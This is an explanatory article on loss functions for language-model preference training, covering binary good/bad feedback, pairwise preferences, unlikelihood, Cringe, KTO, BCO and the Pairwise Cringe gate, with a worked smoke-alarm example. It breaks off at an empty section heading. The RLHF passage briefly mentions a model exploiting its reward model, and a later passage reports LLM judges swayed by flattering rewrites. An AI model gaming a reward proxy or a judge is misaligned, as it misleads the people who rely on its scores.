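# Soft-margin pairwise objectives and binary feedback in language model preference training

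## What do good/bad labels and pairwise preferences tell a language model?

Preference training, a stage in building a language model, adjusts the model's behaviour using judgements of its responses from people or another model. Usually, a judge either labels a single response good or bad, or picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. A loss function is a formula that turns these labels into a number for training to reduce, and one designed for one form of label can't use the other without changes. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapts the Cringe loss, a method for good/bad labels, to pairs. Understanding what such an adaptation has to preserve requires knowing how a language model assigns probability to a response and what each kind of label leaves out.

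### How a model learns from a response

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(i) = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because they must sum to one, raising one token's logit lowers the probabilities of all the others.

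The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens so far. A product of several hundred fractions is tiny, so practitioners add logarithms instead. The result is the sequence log-probability:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its sequence log-probability is about −2.41. Every extra token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long responses tend to have lower totals than short ones, regardless of quality. Dividing the total by the number of tokens gives the average log-probability, here about −0.80.

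Supervised fine-tuning, the usual first step after a model has learned from raw text, needs only prompts and example answers. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is the sequence log-probability with its sign reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

Each fine-tuning step raises the logit of the token in the example and lowers the logits of other tokens, with a larger change when the model gave the correct token little probability. Some implementations also apply the loss to the prompt's tokens. Either way, fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every example, so it can't make use of bad responses. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) distinguishes fine-tuning, which updates the model token by token towards one specific text, from preference training, which works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

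### One prompt, three responses

Suppose a user asks what to do about a smoke alarm that chirps once a minute. An excellent response explains that the battery is probably weak, tells the user to replace it and press the test button, and adds that an old alarm may itself need replacing. A passable response is just "It probably needs a new battery." A harmful response tells the user to take the battery out and leave it out to stop the noise.

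Binary feedback labels a single response as good or bad. Here a judge would call the first response good and the third bad, and might call the second either. A pairwise preference labels one of two responses to the same prompt as better. In the literature, $y_w$ denotes the preferred response (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). A binary-feedback objective, which some papers call pointwise, scores each response separately, while a pairwise objective depends on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt.

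If a judge compares the passable response with the harmful one, and then with the excellent one, the passable response wins the first comparison and loses the second. A developer who has only a binary-feedback objective can still use these pairs by splitting them, treating each preferred response as a good example and each rejected response as a bad one. Xu and colleagues did this to train a model with the original Cringe loss on the human comparisons that AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following benchmark, supplies for 10,000 instructions. In the smoke alarm example, splitting puts the passable response into the training data twice, once as text to make more likely and once as text to make less likely.

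The judge's two comparisons are consistent, since scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the excellent, passable and harmful responses satisfy both. The conflict arises only when the developer discards the other response in each pair, because the passable response is then labeled "good" for beating the harmful one and "bad" for losing to the excellent one. The two resulting updates push the probabilities of the same tokens in opposite directions, and where the passable response ends up depends heavily on how much weight the developer chose to give bad examples in the loss.

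Collisions like this can occur only when a response appears in two pairs, and many preference datasets hold only one pair per prompt. Those datasets still have a milder form of the problem, because a response is labeled "good" for beating whichever response it was paired with. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025) tested how well such labels predict the better response across prompts. They took responses from ordinary comparisons, on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpfulness dialogues, and matched each with a response to a different prompt. Human annotators and ChatGPT then judged which of the two better answered its own prompt. When both responses had won their original comparisons, or both had lost, the judges still preferred one of them in 71% of cases. When one had won and the other had lost, the judges failed to prefer the winner in 48% of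 cases. They preferred the loser in 19% and called the two equal in most of the other 29%. Some of this is noise, because answers to different questions are hard to compare, and two human annotators agreed only 62% to 69% of the time. Even so, the results show that the "good" label is a poor measure of a response's quality across prompts.

### What a pair leaves out

Pairwise labels also omit information, because they don't record whether either response is acceptable. Suppose a fourth response tells the user to smash the alarm with a hammer while it is still wired to the mains. An annotator will prefer the advice to remove the battery, and the resulting label will look exactly like the one recorded when the excellent response beats the passable one, even though both responses are unacceptable in the first pair and tolerable in the second.

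The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, makes the omission precise. It gives each response a score $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers one response to another equal to the sigmoid of the difference in scores:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If the excellent, passable and harmful responses score 3, 1 and −2, the model predicts that the excellent one beats the passable one 88% of the time and that the passable one beats the harmful one 95% of the time. Adding ten to every score leaves these predictions unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine where on the scale acceptable responses begin. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) interprets the probability as the share of a population that prefers the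 first response, and one annotator's label as a random draw from that population.

A reward model puts these scores to work. It is usually a language model with an output that is a single number, and developers train it on pairs by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. The loss falls as the preferred response's score pulls ahead of the rejected one's. It never reaches zero, however, and Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, object to this. The formula takes the true probability of preference to be 1 for every pair, which only an infinite difference in scores could produce, so a response that won narrowly gets the same target as one that won by a mile. A bare preference label, in other words, also omits the size of the gap. Their remedy needs extra information, such as a rating for each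 response, from which they compute a softer target.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model against the reward model. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, and a language model that pursues its score without limit will find responses that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model:

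$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_{ref}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much higher a response's log-probability is under the trained model than under the reference model, averaged over responses that the trained model generates. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly drift from the reference model is penalised. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the standard pairwise loss, is designed to achieve the same goal without a separate reward model.

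### Collecting the labels, and how far to trust them

Binary feedback is easy to gather. A chat product can put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and a user who clicks one labels that reply without seeing a second response. Votes on a web forum work similarly. Kim and colleagues used a dataset of replies to Reddit posts in which the balance of positive and negative votes serves as a rough measure of quality.

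Pairwise preferences take more work to give than good/bad labels because the judge has to read two responses side by side. Cai and Li (2025) note in *Users as Annotators* that professional annotators usually do this work, though companies increasingly show two responses to ordinary users and ask them to choose. The form of the question varies; in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them repeated some of their judgements three days later and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. For preferences they had first called slight, the figure was 59%. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a single comparison can be unreliable.

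*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) documents a different weakness of good/bad verdicts on a large scale. Its data came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The last option, chosen in 17% of all votes, supplies some of the information that a plain pair omits. It has no natural place in a ranking because it expresses no preference between the two answers. The similar platform described in *CoArena* (2026) records this verdict separately and then counts it as a tie. The researchers kept only votes on pairs of models whose versions had not changed, which left 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. If the models did not change, any trend had to come from the voters, their prompts or the site.

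For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The rise persisted when the researchers compared each voter's votes with their own earlier ones, and controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts barely changed it. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. A thumbs-down from 2024 may therefore reflect a stricter standard than one from 2023, so a developer who pools the two may be mixing standards. However, the log contains no text, so the researchers could not check that people were asking the same questions, and the stronger model's share did fall during the first months of 2023, when there were few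 votes.

Steadier labels aren't necessarily more accurate, and the evidence on whether ratings or comparisons are more reliable varies with who judges and what can go wrong. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts both rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons (Kendall's W of 0.795, where 1 is full agreement) than when they came from ratings (0.697), presumably because experts use the rating scale differently. This may not carry over to chatbot replies, which are quite different from paintings. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found that comparisons were easier to manipulate when language models were the judges. They rewrote responses that a judge had rejected to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, then asked again. The judge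 reversed its preference in about 35% of cases when it compared responses directly, against 9% when it scored each one alone. Scoring may be more robust partly because it is less sensitive to small differences. In a separate test on responses of matched quality, the same judges gave identical scores at least 85% of the time but declared a tie in under 8% of direct comparisons.

Good/bad labels and pairwise preferences can carry different information about the same responses. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons of the same responses independently, converted the ratings into preferences, and found that the two disagreed in 58% of 500 human comparisons. That count includes cases where one method gave a tie and the other a winner, so outright reversals were fewer. Still, pairs clearly hold information that separate verdicts on the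 same responses would not reproduce, and splitting them into individually labeled responses discards it. When Xu and colleagues took up the problem, methods for good/bad labels already existed, but most of the data developers had collected came in pairs. The question was whether a loss built for good/bad labels could use those pairs without discarding the comparison.

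## How is a model trained on responses labelled good or bad?

For responses labelled good, the ordinary cross-entropy loss works because it raises the probability of their tokens. Reversing the sign of this loss for bad responses lowers the probability of each token, but the reversed loss has no minimum, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The gradient on the token's logit has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so it is largest when the token is already almost impossible. Training would therefore mostly push down tokens that the model had long stopped producing, and could damage the rest of its behaviour.

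Unlikelihood, Cringe, KTO and BCO avoid this because their push against bad text fades as that text becomes unlikely. These losses differ mainly in what they compare the bad text with, which matters when a developer wants to adapt one of them to pairs.

### Unlikelihood

Unlikelihood training began as a cure for repetition. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, found that a language model trained with cross-entropy repeated itself badly when it always chose the most probable next token. On average, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Their fix was a penalty on particular tokens. If $b$ is a token to discourage and $p_b$ is the probability that the model gives it at that position, the penalty is

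$$\mathcal{L}_{UL} = -\log(1 - p_b)$$

The penalty is 2.30 when the model gives the token a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and about 0.01 at 0.01. Welleck and colleagues penalised tokens that had appeared earlier in the text, so they needed no human labels. This cut the share of repeated four-word sequences from 44.2% to 28.3%, and to 5.8% when they also penalised repeats in text the model had generated. A developer with binary feedback can apply the same formula to every token of a response labelled bad and add up the results.

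The gradient on the logits shows what the penalty does to the rest of the vocabulary. Under the softmax, raising the bad token's own logit changes $p_b$ at a rate of $p_b(1 - p_b)$, and raising the logit of another token $j$ changes $p_b$ at a rate of $-p_b p_j$. The penalty in turn changes with $p_b$ at a rate of $1/(1 - p_b)$. Multiplying these together gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{UL}}{\partial s_b} = p_b, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{UL}}{\partial s_j} = -\,p_b \cdot \frac{p_j}{1 - p_b}$$

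Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the bad token's logit falls in proportion to $p_b$ and every other logit rises. The logit of token $j$ rises by a fraction $p_j/(1-p_b)$ of that fall. This fraction is the probability that token $j$ would have if the bad token were banned, so the rises add up to the fall and the most likely alternatives rise the most. In a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, penalising the first lowers its logit by 0.665 and raises the other two by 0.486 and 0.179.

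Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) criticise unlikelihood training for these rises in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*. They divide the vocabulary at each position into the correct next token, the tokens to suppress, and irrelevant tokens. They argue that unlikelihood training accidentally promotes the irrelevant tokens and may even fail to suppress the tokens it targets. The algebra supports both criticisms, but under different conditions.

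Penalising a token can fail to suppress it when other tokens at the same position are also penalised, because each penalty raises the others' logits. If two penalised tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the second receives a downward push of 0.1 from its own penalty and an upward push of 0.15 from the other's, so it becomes more likely. This can happen in Welleck and colleagues' setting, where every earlier token in the text is a candidate for a penalty, but not with a response labelled bad, which has exactly one token at each position.

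Penalising a token can make irrelevant tokens more likely, which is a bigger problem for binary feedback than it was for reducing repetition. Welleck and colleagues trained on ordinary text, where each position also has a correct token, and cross-entropy on that token makes all the others less likely. If cross-entropy and the penalty have equal weights, an irrelevant token becomes more likely only when the penalised token has a probability above 0.5. A bad response has no correct token at any position, so nothing offsets the increase.

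Penalising a token mostly benefits the alternatives that the model already ranks highest. Suppose a harmful answer about the chirping smoke alarm begins "Just remove the", and the model gives "battery" a probability of 0.6 and "batteries" 0.2. Penalising "battery" pushes the other tokens up, and half of that push goes to "batteries", which leads to the same bad advice. If "cover" had been the runner-up, the same update would have done some good. The loss has no term that distinguishes the two cases, so Jiang and colleagues are right that the replacement is uncontrolled. A single update does, however, favour plausible words over random ones.

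Repeated updates may do more damage. Jiang and colleagues plotted the probabilities of a model trained with unlikelihood on its own generated text. Late in a passage, the model had low confidence in every prediction, and the chosen token was only slightly more probable than the alternatives. At a higher learning rate, the same method often produced ungrammatical repetition.

One paper proposes a contrastive loss that compares the penalised tokens directly with the correct token, and its gradient leaves all other logits unchanged. The paper reports tests on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The model repeated 50.9% of four-token sequences with cross-entropy, 33.9% with the basic unlikelihood penalty, 14.4% after further unlikelihood training on generated text, and 0.8% with the contrastive loss. The figure for human text was 1.1%.

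The gap is large, but the irrelevant tokens may not account for all of it. The contrastive loss also penalised only the 60 most recent tokens instead of all earlier ones, and it could be trained at a higher learning rate than the stronger unlikelihood method. When crowd workers compared passages from those two models that contained little repetition, they preferred the contrastive model's in 48% of cases and the unlikelihood model's in 43%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

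### Cringe

Jiang and colleagues' contrast needs a correct token to compare with each bad one, but a response labelled bad doesn't contain one. In *The Cringe Loss*, Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) had the model supply a substitute. Cringe stands for "ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration". The method, called Binary Cringe here to distinguish it from the later pairwise version, treats good and bad responses differently.

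On good responses it is plain cross-entropy. At each position in a bad response, the training code finds the $k$ tokens with the highest logits, leaving out the bad token itself, and samples one of them using a softmax over those $k$ logits. Adolphs and colleagues set $k$ to 5. If $s_b$ is the logit of the bad token and $s_a$ that of the sampled alternative, the loss at that position is

$$\mathcal{L}_{Cr} = \log\big(1 + \exp(s_b - s_a)\big)$$

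This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for a vocabulary that contains only the two tokens, with the alternative as the correct answer. The full objective adds the two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{Cr}$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the bad examples count. Adolphs and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 5.

Suppose the bad token has a logit of 3 and the sampled alternative a logit of 2. The loss is $\log(1 + e)$, or 1.313. Its gradient is $\sigma(1) = 0.731$ on the bad token's logit and −0.731 on the alternative's, so a training step pushes the first down and the second up equally. The gradient on every other logit is zero, though changes to the model's weights will move some of them indirectly. Once training has reversed the two logits, the loss is 0.313 and the gradient's magnitude is 0.269. The gradient keeps shrinking as the alternative's logit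 rises further above the bad token's.

The size of this push differs from that of unlikelihood in a way that is easy to miss. Softmax probabilities are proportional to exponentiated logits, so the push can also be written as

$$\sigma(s_b - s_a) = \frac{p_b}{p_b + p_a}$$

The strength of the Cringe push depends on how the bad token compares with one other token, whereas the unlikelihood push depends only on the bad token's own probability. Suppose twenty tokens would fit a position equally well, each with a probability of 0.05, and the bad response uses one of them. Unlikelihood pushes that token down with a strength of 0.05, and Cringe with a strength of 0.5. Open-ended writing has many such positions, so Cringe will often act much more strongly on the same bad response when the two losses have the same weight.

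That strength can be a drawback, because a label on a whole response doesn't identify which words made it bad. The advice to take the battery out and leave it out contains "the", "and" and "it", and Cringe contrasts each of them with an alternative, just as it does the harmful words. Cross-entropy training on good responses, which use the same common words, has to offset this. Adolphs and colleagues observed that removing one fault, such as self-contradiction, sometimes reduced performance on other dialogue data, and they recommend controlling the trade-off through $\alpha$ or the number of iterations.

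Cringe also only partly answers Jiang and colleagues' objection. Limiting the alternatives to the top $k$ stops the loss from directly raising the probability of unlikely tokens, but the model's own ranking still determines which tokens gain. In the smoke alarm example, the sampler would choose "batteries" at least half the time and train the model to prefer it to "battery". Adolphs and colleagues state that the model must already be "sufficiently good" to offer reasonable alternatives, and they had not fully analysed what happens when it isn't. A capable model that occasionally produces bad text probably meets this condition, but if a model's top five continuations are all harmful, the loss merely replaces one harmful token with another.

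The "iterative" in the name refers to a training loop around the loss. After training the model on the original data, the developer has it answer the training prompts, labels the new responses good or bad, adds them to the dataset, and trains again. Adolphs and colleagues labelled the new responses with a classifier trained on the original labels, which makes the result depend on the classifier, though people could supply the labels instead. The loop is appealing because it penalises mistakes that the current model makes, while the original bad examples may come from people or a different model.

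### How Cringe performed in 2022

Adolphs and colleagues tested the loss on three dialogue tasks, using models that were small for the time. For the first two tasks, they started from BlenderBot, a 400-million-parameter chatbot trained on Reddit conversations. In the safety task, the model had to reply to toxic comments without being toxic itself, and a classifier judged whether each reply was safe. In the contradiction task, another classifier judged whether the model's replies were consistent with the conversation so far.

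The third task, Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search (FITS), is the closest to binary feedback from real users. It contains about 22,000 conversations in which people marked each of a chatbot's responses as good or bad. For this task, Adolphs and colleagues trained BlenderBot 2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that can use a search engine. They scored replies by F1, which measures word overlap with a human-written reply. The table shows the test results.

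| Model | Safe replies, by classifier (%) | Safe replies, by Perspective API (%) | Consistent replies (%) | FITS F1, familiar topics | FITS F1, unseen topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.4 | 77.2 | 79.3 | 14.7 | 15.3 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7 | 93.8 | 92.3 | 16.8 | 18.5 |
| Cringe, one iteration | 94.5 | 97.5 | 95.3 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| Cringe, two iterations | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.5 | 18.0 | 17.8 |

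The striking safety result comes from the same classifier that labelled the model's responses between iterations. A model trained on a classifier's labels should score well with that classifier, whether or not its replies are safe in a broader sense. The scores from Perspective API, a separate service for scoring toxicity, are therefore more convincing. On those scores, both versions of Cringe still beat unlikelihood, by about four and six points.

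Director, a model with a second output layer that scores each candidate token as good or bad, was a stronger competitor than unlikelihood. It reached 95.2% on the classifier and 100.0% on Perspective API, and a single iteration of Cringe did slightly worse on both measures. Cringe had the practical advantage of needing no change to the model's architecture.

Safe replies were not always good ones. The iterated Cringe model responded to one obscene comment by saying it was sorry the user felt that way and asking whether they had any pets. To check that the model hadn't just learned to reply with pleasantries, Adolphs and colleagues also measured F1, the word overlap with a single human reply, on ordinary conversations. F1 rose slightly, from 15.9 for the starting model to 16.6, but it is a crude measure and all of these scores are low.

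On FITS, the second iteration, which trained the model on more of its own labelled output, helped on familiar topics and hurt on topics absent from the training data, where F1 fell from 18.4 to 17.8. Unlikelihood did best on the unseen topics, by a tenth of a point. Adolphs and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause, and their perplexity figures are consistent with that. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the human replies, rose between the first and second iterations from 9.3 to 10.1 on familiar topics and from 9.6 to 11.6 on unseen ones.

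### KTO

Unlikelihood and Cringe act on one token at a time, while KTO and BCO, both from 2024, give each response a single score. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) named KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and grow less sensitive to further changes as they move away from that point.

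The score is the log-ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model:

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

A response's log-probability tends to fall with its length, so no single threshold on it could sensibly separate good responses from bad. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability corrects for this. When training starts, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every response scores zero, whatever its length. After that, the score measures how much training has changed the response's probability. This requires holding a second model in memory and running it on every example.

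KTO compares the score with a baseline $z_0$ that many responses share. The loss on a response is

$$\mathcal{L}_{KTO} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big] & \text{if the response is good} \\ \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big] & \text{if the response is bad} \end{cases}$$

The constant $\beta$, often 0.1, sets how quickly the sigmoid flattens, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the good and bad examples. With both weights at 1, a baseline of 2 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, a response that scores 10 has a loss of 0.31 if it is labelled good and 0.69 if it is labelled bad.

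In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, which is the average score of responses that the trained model would generate itself. Generating these responses during training would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate $z_0$ instead. Within each small batch, they pair every prompt with the response to another prompt, average the scores of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. They reason that a model can raise the score of good responses crudely, for instance by making polite phrases more likely after any prompt. This would also raise the scores of the mismatched pairs, and therefore the baseline $z_0$, so the loss would hardly improve unless the model favoured good responses to their own prompts.

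This argument needs a qualification, since Ethayarajh and colleagues treat $z_0$ as a constant when they compute the gradient. The baseline therefore changes how hard the loss pushes on each response and never the direction of the push. Writing $u$ for $\beta(r - z_0)$, the gradient for a good response is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{KTO} = -\lambda_D\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1 - \sigma(u)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

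and for a bad response it has the opposite sign, with $\lambda_U$ in place of $\lambda_D$. All the tokens in a response share the same factor, so they move up or down together.

The factor $\sigma(u)(1 - \sigma(u))$ peaks at 0.25, when the score equals the baseline, and shrinks as the score moves away in either direction. At $u = \pm 5$ it is 0.0066, less than 3% of the peak. With $\beta = 0.1$, a 100-token response is that far from the baseline when the average log-probability of its tokens has shifted by 0.5.

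It makes sense for the gradient to shrink toward zero when the model has already learned an example, but KTO's gradient also shrinks when the model has the example badly wrong, such as when training has made a good response far less likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as an advantage because human feedback contains many errors, so such an example may be mislabelled. They acknowledge that KTO may also ignore difficult but correct examples, and suggest using a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data to counter this. In contrast, Cringe's push against a bad token grows toward its maximum of 1 as that token becomes more probable relative to its alternative.

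To find out which parts of the loss matter, Ethayarajh and colleagues removed them one at a time while training a version of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters. The full loss scored 53.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 52.6% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Fixing the baseline at zero reduced these scores to 49.5% and 49.0%. Removing the reference model and retuning the weight on good examples gave 47.5% and 51.6%, and made the scores more sensitive to that weight. The baseline and the reference model both seem to help, but training can work without either one, and the results have no error bars. The baseline should matter least when the model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the same good responses, because the estimate of $z_0$ then soon approaches zero and, according to Ethayarajh and colleagues, a developer can skip it.

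The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let KTO correct for an imbalance between good and bad examples, which is common in data from feedback buttons. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise setting them so that the total weight of the good examples is 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With ten bad responses for every good one, each good response would count 10 to 15 times as much as a bad one. For tasks such as preventing toxicity, where avoiding bad outputs matters more than producing excellent ones, they advise giving the bad examples more total weight. In their tests, KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters.

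### BCO

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from a simpler idea: treat the language model as a classifier that predicts whether a response is good. Its score is KTO's log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$, which serves as the logit of the prediction "good". The usual loss for such a classifier is binary cross-entropy, and Jung and colleagues prove that on paired data it is an upper bound on the DPO loss. BCO adds two corrections, a reward shift $\delta$ and a weight $w(x)$ that depends on the prompt:

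$$\mathcal{L}_{BCO} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{good}\big[\log \sigma(r_\beta - \delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{bad}\big[w(x)\,\log \sigma(\delta - r_\beta)\big], \qquad r_\beta = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

The shift $\delta$ is the midpoint between the average score of good responses and the average score of bad ones, and Jung and colleagues track it with a moving average during training. It has the same role as $z_0$ in KTO. Suppose training has made all the responses in the dataset less likely, so that good ones score −1 on average and bad ones −3. A classifier with its threshold at zero would misclassify a typical good response, with a loss of 1.313, even though the model separates good from bad quite well. Moving the threshold to the midpoint, −2, reduces that loss to 0.313.

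The weight $w(x)$ addresses a problem specific to unpaired data. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most of its thumbs-up labels will be on writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down labels on coding prompts. The model could then reduce the loss by lowering the score of anything that looks like code, without learning to tell good code from bad.

Jung and colleagues correct for this by training a small classifier to estimate, from the prompt alone, how likely the response was to get a thumbs-up. They weight each bad response by the odds of a thumbs-up. If writing prompts earn a thumbs-up 80% of the time and coding prompts 10%, a bad response to a writing prompt gets a weight of 4 and a bad response to a coding prompt gets 0.11. The weighted bad responses then cover roughly the same mix of prompts as the good ones.

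Jung and colleagues tested the two corrections on StableLM-2, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The plain classifier loss won 12.2% of comparisons. The reward shift alone raised this to 13.8%, prompt weighting alone to 14.8%, and both together to 16.2%. These gains are modest. Jung and colleagues also simulated the feedback from an existing dataset of rated responses, counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down.

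Labels made this way depend heavily on the cut-off and the rater. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve language models rate single responses ten times each. Even the most consistent models gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time, and some models rated responses that had lost a comparison between 7 and 8 out of 10 on average.

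BCO and KTO differ most in how they treat examples that the model gets badly wrong. For a good response whose score, including the factor $\beta$, is 5 below the baseline, the factor that scales the gradient is 0.993 in BCO and 0.0066 in KTO. Because BCO gives such examples the most weight and KTO gives them almost none, BCO should be better at learning difficult cases but more vulnerable to wrong labels.

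The evidence conflicts on which behaviour is preferable. When Ethayarajh and colleagues changed KTO to use the logarithm of the sigmoid, as BCO does, its scores fell to 42.5% on GSM8K and 43.2% on BIG-Bench Hard. But Jung and colleagues found that BCO beat KTO on their simulated feedback, and that KTO did not improve StableLM-2 on two of three datasets.

Part of the disagreement may come from the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Jung and colleagues used $10^{-6}$ for every method, while Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for KTO because its scores, measured from the baseline, tend to be much smaller than DPO's. KTO's gradient also contains a factor that is 0.25, its maximum, at the start of training, when every score equals the baseline, while BCO's is 0.5. Jung and colleagues may therefore have undertrained KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues' variant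 isn't a fair test of BCO either, because it kept KTO's baseline and had neither of BCO's corrections.

Unlikelihood penalizes each token in a bad response based only on that token's own probability. Cringe compares each bad token with another token sampled from the model at the same position. KTO and BCO compare the whole response with a baseline shared with responses to other prompts. None of these methods compares a response with a second response to the same prompt, as training on preference pairs does.

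## How does the Pairwise Cringe loss turn a binary-feedback objective into a pairwise one?

Xu and colleagues make the Binary Cringe loss pairwise by applying it to both responses in a pair and multiplying the result by a number between 0 and 1. This multiplier shrinks as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so a pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin contributes little to training. Because the multiplier depends on the model's own probabilities, training can reduce the loss by changing the multiplier as well as the quantity it multiplies.

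### The margin and the gate

The margin is the difference between the two responses' sequence log-probabilities under the model being trained:

$$M(x, y_w, y_l) = \log p(y_w \mid x) - \log p(y_l \mid x)$$

At a margin of zero, the model is equally likely to generate either response. At a negative margin, it is more likely to generate the rejected one. The margin feeds into a gate, a sigmoid with two settings, $b$ and $\tau$:

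$$g(x, y_w, y_l) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{b - M(x, y_w, y_l)}{\tau}\right)$$

and the gate multiplies the binary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{Pair} = g \cdot \mathcal{L}_{Bin}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{Bin} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(x, y_w) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{Cr}(x, y_l)$$

Inside $\mathcal{L}_{Bin}$, the preferred response takes the place of the good example and the rejected response that of the bad one.

Suppose the model gives the excellent answer about the chirping smoke alarm a sequence log-probability of −119 and the harmful answer −79, so the margin is −40. Much of this gap may come from length, since the harmful answer is shorter. With $b = -10$ and $\tau = 10$, the gate is $\sigma(3) = 0.953$, so the binary loss on this pair keeps nearly all its weight. If training later raises the margin to +20, the gate falls to $\sigma(-3) = 0.047$, about a twentieth of its earlier value.

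The bias $b$ is the margin at which the gate equals 0.5. A lower $b$ makes the gate close at a smaller margin, so the loss pushes the two responses apart less. With $b = -10$, the gate has already fallen to 0.269 when the two responses are equally likely. A developer who wants preferred responses to be much more likely than rejected ones would choose a positive $b$.

The temperature $\tau$ sets how gradually the gate closes. The gate falls from 0.953 to 0.047 over a span of $6\tau$, which is 60 units of log-probability when $\tau$ is 10 and 6 when $\tau$ is 1. These figures use summed log-probabilities because sums make the mechanism easier to follow. Xu and colleagues divide log-probabilities by length in their published code, so the same settings behave quite differently there.

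Xu and colleagues got their best results when the weight $\alpha$ on the Cringe term was between 0.005 and 0.01. If the cross-entropy on the preferred response is 119 and the Cringe losses on the harmful answer's tokens add up to 100, an $\alpha$ of 0.01 gives $\mathcal{L}_{Bin}$ = 119 + 0.01 × 100 = 120, almost all of which is cross-entropy. The value of $\mathcal{L}_{Bin}$ matters for training here, as well as its gradient, whereas normally only the gradient of a loss matters.

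### Two routes through the gradient

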